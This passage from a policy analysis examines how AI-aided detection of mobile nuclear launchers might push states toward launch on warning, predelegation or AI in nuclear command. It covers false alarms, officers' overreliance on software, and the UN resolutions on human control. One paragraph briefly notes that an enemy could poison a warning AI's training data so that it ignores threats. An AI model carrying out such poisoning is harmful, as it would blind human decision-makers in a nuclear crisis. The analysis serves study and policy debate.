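The law also gives Kim sole authority over nuclear use. It created a command organisation to assist him, but APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* predicts that this organisation's role will be nominal. North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026 and put it online in November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the changes strengthen Kim's authority over the nuclear forces. This is consistent with conditional control, under which Kim would keep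 control of the weapons in peacetime and hand it over only when a war seemed near.

The plan's success may depend on where the warheads are. Arceneaux and Feaver write that a commission of the ruling party holds them in peacetime and that missile crews receive them only after Kim authorises it. Kristensen and Korda also count all of North Korea's warheads as stored. A surprise attack that killed Kim might therefore leave the crews without the warheads they need to carry out the plan. Putting warheads on the missiles in peacetime would make the threat much more credible but an accident more likely. Analysts cited in *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, a 2022 Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News, warned that delegating authority in a crisis could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation.

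### Has Pakistan delegated authority?

The prime minister chairs Pakistan's National Command Authority, but Arceneaux and Feaver think the military's Strategic Plans Division holds the real authority. Since Pakistan stores its warheads in parts, a field commander in peacetime probably has neither a complete weapon nor permission to fire one.

They think this would change early in a crisis. Pakistan's leaders can quickly give lower commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons, and technical teams at the bases can probably bypass the locks if no code arrives. Pakistan also has a military reason to delegate. It threatens to use nuclear weapons against an invading Indian army, and Indian troops might overrun the launchers or cut their communications before an order from headquarters arrived.

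This part of the evidence is rather old, as the works Arceneaux and Feaver cite date from 2004 to 2014. Those works describe what Pakistan's system permits, but no occasion when Pakistan handed over authority. Pakistan has most likely prepared to delegate authority but not done so in peacetime. In a war, India could not assume that authority was still centralized, because it could not easily tell when Pakistan had delegated it.

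### Which states would feel the pressure first

North Korea and Pakistan are more exposed than China but less able to launch on warning. India can hit Pakistani bases within six minutes, and Clary doubts that India or Pakistan could detect an attack and respond in time. North Korea has no known early-warning satellites, and its enemies can fire from South Korea or from ships nearby. China is the state most visibly moving towards launch on warning, because it has silos and sensors, and because an enemy's land-based missiles would take half an hour to reach it.

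Pakistan would probably respond to better Indian surveillance by assembling and dispersing its weapons earlier in a crisis, despite the danger from militants.

North Korea faces the strongest pressure to give officers advance authority to fire, since South Korea openly plans to kill the North's leaders if the North attacks. But a ruler who fears a coup may not want officers to be able to fire without him. Schwartz and Horowitz note that political leaders are often reluctant to give up personal control over such decisions. An announced plan for automatic retaliation lets Kim claim the benefit of delegating in advance while keeping his officers unsure when, or whether, they would receive that authority.

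Distrust of officers may lead China to prefer launch on warning to predelegation, because launch on warning keeps the decision in Beijing. Since 2023 President Xi Jinping has removed two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, along with other senior officers, and has put officers from the navy and air force in charge. The US Department of Defense says that removals across the armed forces have reduced Chinese leaders' confidence in their senior officers. Even with launch on warning, however, Xi would have to leave complete weapons with missile crews every day. The corruption behind the purges also made it less certain that missiles would launch when ordered, because some silo lids did not work properly.

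Better American sensors might not lead any of these states to predelegate authority to fire. Arceneaux and Feaver compared eight nuclear states outside the two superpowers, including South Africa, which later gave up its weapons, and found that vulnerability to nuclear attack was a poor predictor of how much authority a government delegated. China and India kept tight control even though their arsenals were vulnerable, and Britain left its crews able to fire even after the Soviet threat had gone. Fear of losing a conventional war was a better predictor, as in Pakistan, North Korea and Cold War France. The sample is small and the states are secretive, but the pattern suggests AI would encourage predelegation more by helping a rival's army win quickly than by finding missiles.

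The pressure would change little for Russia and the United States, because both can already launch on warning. Russia has more reason to rely on launching on warning, since it depends more on land-based missiles to retaliate and it is unclear how many of its submarines are usually at sea.

Britain can do almost nothing more to launch sooner or delegate authority to fire. Its submarine crews can already fire without a code, and an incoming missile is no danger to a submarine that the enemy cannot find. If Russia did find the submarine on patrol, the crew might not know until they heard a torpedo, and the prime minister's letter telling them whether to retaliate would be lost with the submarine.

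## Whether exposed states would turn to AI themselves

A state whose missiles are becoming easier to find might also decide that it needs more AI of its own. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A state that is sure it can retaliate can afford to let a rival get ahead in AI, because no lead in AI makes it safe to invade a country that can destroy the invader's cities.
2. AI-aided detection takes that assurance away.
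3. The state must then match its rival's AI to stay safe.
4. Because the rival's systems work within minutes, the state must also let its own AI make more of the decisions.

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argued in 2018 that AI could upset the balance between great powers by making retaliation less credible, even if it could not destroy a whole arsenal. They thought leaders would then feel more pressure to strike first, or would build more dangerous weapons to compensate. They also thought the resulting arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI. Saalman (2026) summarises their argument in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*.

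### Testing the argument

States that are sure of their retaliation don't seem to hold back on AI. The United States probably has the most secure retaliation of any country, and it has the best-documented uses of AI in its nuclear forces. Such states have other reasons to want AI, because nuclear weapons may protect a state from conquest but don't stop it from losing a war over Taiwan or a stretch of border. Indian official publications on military AI, for instance, deal mainly with border incursions, terrorism and conventional war. A state that lost confidence in its retaliation would therefore probably be adopting AI already, but the loss could make it adopt AI faster or use it more in its nuclear forces.

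Detection also threatens North Korea and Pakistan much more than Russia or the United States. But governments act on the threats they perceive, so if Chinese leaders believed that American software could track their trucks, they might respond as if it could, even if the trucks were still well hidden.

A state can use AI to look for enemy drones without giving it any part in the decision to fire. Whether the state would also give AI a part in that decision depends on what AI can do for a defender and whether something simpler would work as well.

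### What AI could do for a defender

AI could speed up warning of an attack, but only a little. Chinese alerts reportedly reach a command centre within four minutes of a launch, and detection takes up to 90 seconds of that. Even if AI made every step after detection instant, it would save at most two and a half minutes.

| Attack | Left after a four-minute alert | Left if AI removes all delay after detection |
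|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile, United States to China | about 26 minutes | about 28 minutes |
| Submarine missile from 4,000 km | 10 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Submarine missile on a low trajectory | 6 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Indian missile fired at Pano Aqil | under 2 minutes | under 4.5 minutes |

Even with faster software, none of the last three cases leaves the 15 minutes that Lieber and Press thought Russian leaders would need. A state that wanted to launch on warning would therefore have to make up the difference by shortening its leaders' deliberation. This is the strongest reason to think that adopting AI could lead to letting it make decisions.

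AI might be more useful for finding out whether a rival is tracking the launchers. A radar satellite has to transmit, so receivers on the ground can detect when it is imaging an area. Suppose a rival's satellites would image any given valley on one pass in ten by chance. The probability that they would image the valley where a launcher was hiding on five passes in a row by chance would be one in 100,000. With many launchers and thousands of passes, some coincidences would still occur, and AI could help distinguish them from real tracking. This could reveal a breakthrough in detection that the state would otherwise miss. But the method would not work against cameras, which transmit nothing. It would also require a record of where every launcher had been, and a rival would have a strong incentive to steal that record.

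AI can also help a state defend against drones and hackers. Saalman describes Indrajaal, an Indian system that uses AI to counter drones and could protect nuclear sites. In 2020 the Chinese military reportedly ordered an AI system for early warning of cyberattacks.

Exposed states could also use AI to plan how they would disperse their mobile launchers. A program could simulate sending out the whole force thousands of times to show where the trucks would queue, and it could time their movements to avoid satellites. A rival who obtained the program might be able to predict where the launchers would go, but crews could reduce this risk by choosing at random among several good routes.

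### False alarms and advice nobody can check

In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) explain why AI is difficult to use in nuclear command. There is little data to train it on, because no country with modern warning systems has suffered a nuclear attack. A program that does well in simulations may fail in an actual crisis. Its recommendations can also seem more objective than a person's, so officers under pressure may rely on them too much.

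This overreliance could cancel out an improvement in the software. If one false alarm a year reached the officers on duty and they dismissed 99 in every 100, they would accept one as real about once a century. If AI halved the number of false alarms, but the officers trusted it so much that they dismissed only nine in ten, they would accept one about every 20 years.

Officers might also trust the software too little. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber governance whom Saalman cites, expects people to doubt the decisions of AI in nuclear control systems during an emergency because they can't see how it reaches them. If officers stopped to check every decision, the state would lose the time it had hoped to gain.

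An exposed state that relied on AI for warning would also give its rival a new target. Mennesson and Harjani warn that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that the system ignored particular threats, and that this might go unnoticed until a crisis. The rival in this argument has better AI, so it would probably be better at this kind of attack too. The exposed state could therefore end up less secure than before.

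### What the nuclear states do now

Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many nuclear command systems. They say analysts assume that it mainly does support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and routinely monitoring the forces. On this view, AI has little role in authorising launches, choosing targets or advising leaders in a crisis. Analysts have to rely on assumption because all nine states keep their command systems secret. Kristensen and Korda cite Saalman's study to support this assumption, so the two sources are not independent.

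The evidence for the United States mostly fits the assumption. Drones inspect the surface of B-52 bombers, and the agency that maintains the warheads uses AI in modelling and simulation. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, partly for work on nuclear weapons security. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident missile, and the guidance system of the Minuteman III, the American silo-based missile, does not learn.

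But some American plans come closer to nuclear decisions. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists possible uses of AI in low-frequency radio receivers and in the system for presidential conference calls. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but that AI would stay subordinate to people. Speeding up decisions goes beyond maintenance, and AI used for that could end up giving advice in a crisis.

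Saalman describes Chinese work on combining data from several radars, and an air force academy that has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic gliders, weapons that manoeuvre on the way to their targets. Both would help with early warning. The evidence that China has put AI in the missiles themselves is weaker, and consists largely of reasons why it would be useful in a missile such as the DF-26. Chinese discussions of AI do not cover the missiles on China's submarines.

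India appears to use AI in manufacturing some of its nuclear-capable missiles and in managing equipment on new warships, including nuclear vessels. The government says very little about nuclear uses of AI. A 2022 defence ministry report covers a wide range of military AI but does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian diplomats have refused to discuss the subject with Saalman.

There is much less public evidence about the other states, and most of it is indirect. Britain uses the same Trident missile as the United States, so the lack of any mention of AI in that missile applies to Britain too. Saalman reports that India's Rafale fighters have AI reconnaissance equipment from the French company Thales. France's nuclear-capable Rafales may have it as well, but that would not show how France would decide to use nuclear weapons.

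Russia's best-known automated system, Perimeter, dates from the Cold War. Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" for systems trained on large amounts of data, not ones that follow rules written in advance. By that definition Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, is probably not AI, but it shows that a state can automate part of its retaliation without modern AI. For Pakistan and North Korea, little is public beyond their diplomatic positions.

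The known uses of AI do not fit the argument well. If lost deterrence were the main reason for adopting AI, the most exposed states should be using it most, but the United States has the most documented uses. This may be partly because it publishes far more than the others. The argument may also describe something that has not happened yet, since no state has suddenly lost a second-strike capability it used to rely on.

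### Promises to keep humans in control

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their governments had held their first official talks on AI that May, without producing a joint statement. A year later, in a paper on arms control, the Chinese government returned to an older and vaguer phrase, calling for human control of "relevant weapons systems". Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position could change. American policy is uncertain too. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop". The Trump administration published no review in 2025, but it had not explicitly dropped the promise when Saalman wrote.

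The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that would on their own start a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The table combines the votes with positions described by Saalman and by Mennesson and Harjani, and with the British and French policy quoted in the resolution.

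| State | Vote | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | against | a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision (2022); the resolution left out AI's benefits |
| Britain and France | against | human control of actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions; the resolution left out AI's benefits |
| Russia | against | the nuclear states should discuss the issue among themselves first |
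| China | abstained | human control over the decision (2024); objections similar to those of other nuclear states |
| India | abstained | little public detail on nuclear uses |
| Pakistan | abstained | the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences between nuclear states |
| North Korea and Israel | against | – |

A state can vote against the resolution without wanting machines to launch its missiles. The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control, and their stated objection was that the resolution did not mention AI's benefits. Pakistan's complaint is relevant because the resolution covers nuclear command systems but not AI that finds launchers. A state could therefore comply fully while using such AI to make its rival's arsenal vulnerable.

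Governments have kept discussing military AI but show little sign of agreeing on nuclear command. In June 2026 UN members met in Geneva for what *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first UN gathering on military AI. On 4 December a UN conference of the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

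The US–China statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both governments could say they had kept their word even if a program filtered the warning data, ranked the options and recommended one, and a president approved it in two minutes. The American, British and French promises also cover actions critical to informing the decision, so they would restrict such a program more, depending on what counts as human involvement.

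Nobody has a good way to check governments' promises not to let AI launch nuclear weapons. A satellite can photograph a silo, but not the software in a command bunker. In peacetime a government has little reason to break its promise, because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war. A government that thought its missiles were about to be destroyed would have more reason, and its rivals would probably not find out in time.

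### Simpler responses than AI

An exposed state can often get as much protection from building more launchers as from adopting AI. In the North Korean example, going from ten launchers to twenty cut the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 35 to 12 per cent. AI that instead doubled each launcher's chance of escape, from 10 to 20 per cent, would cut the attacker's chance to 11 per cent.

The benefit of more launchers is also easier to predict than the benefit of AI. A state knows how many launchers it has built, but it cannot know before a war how much its software will help them hide. More launchers would not help, though, if one breakthrough let an enemy track them all. In that case, AI that showed the state it was being tracked could be more useful than another ten launchers.

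Chen and Zhu warn of an AI arms race, but they also suggest responses that don't need AI. A defender could attack the enemy's sensors, deceive them or make its own silos more resistant to attack. It could also use AI to fool the enemy's software.

Even the United States might prefer mobile launchers. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that AI and better sensors could threaten the country's missile submarines. It proposed exploring a long-range missile on a mobile launcher as a solution. This was not official policy, and AI-aided tracking threatens mobile launchers too, but having both submarines and mobile launchers would still make a disarming strike harder.

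Some responses cost almost nothing. Authorising officers in advance to fire, for instance, takes only written instructions.

The states with the strongest reason to adopt AI may benefit least from it. North Korea has no known early-warning satellites to supply an AI system with data, and faster warning would hardly help Pakistan while its warheads are in storage. Either country might obtain software from abroad, but it would then have to trust a foreign program with the locations of its nuclear weapons.

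### Does China fit the argument best?

China has both a motive and the means to turn to AI. Its ability to retaliate against the United States was in doubt for decades, and unlike North Korea or Pakistan, it has a strong AI industry and its own warning satellites and radars. In November 2025 the Chinese government listed strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities its nuclear forces need. Both involve processing a lot of data in a few minutes, which is where AI could help most.

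China has responded to the exposure of its nuclear forces mainly by building silos and mobile launchers. It has also pursued military AI for many purposes other than nuclear war. Its military AI would probably look much the same today even if its missiles had always been safe, so their vulnerability likely explains no more than a small part of it.

China also has reasons not to let AI decide. In a nuclear war, orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, to the launch units, according to a study Saalman cites. This keeps the decision with very few people, and Xi, who has removed so many of his own commanders, is unlikely to hand it to a program. Distrust of officers who might take bribes or plot coups could instead make AI more appealing, but Xi would then have to trust the people who wrote and maintained the software.

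China will therefore probably use AI to detect and interpret an attack but leave the order to fire to humans. This is a smaller change than the fourth step of the argument predicts, but it could still be dangerous. If a nearby submarine launched a missile, Xi might have eight minutes to decide whether to fire, relying on evidence that software had selected and nobody had time to check.
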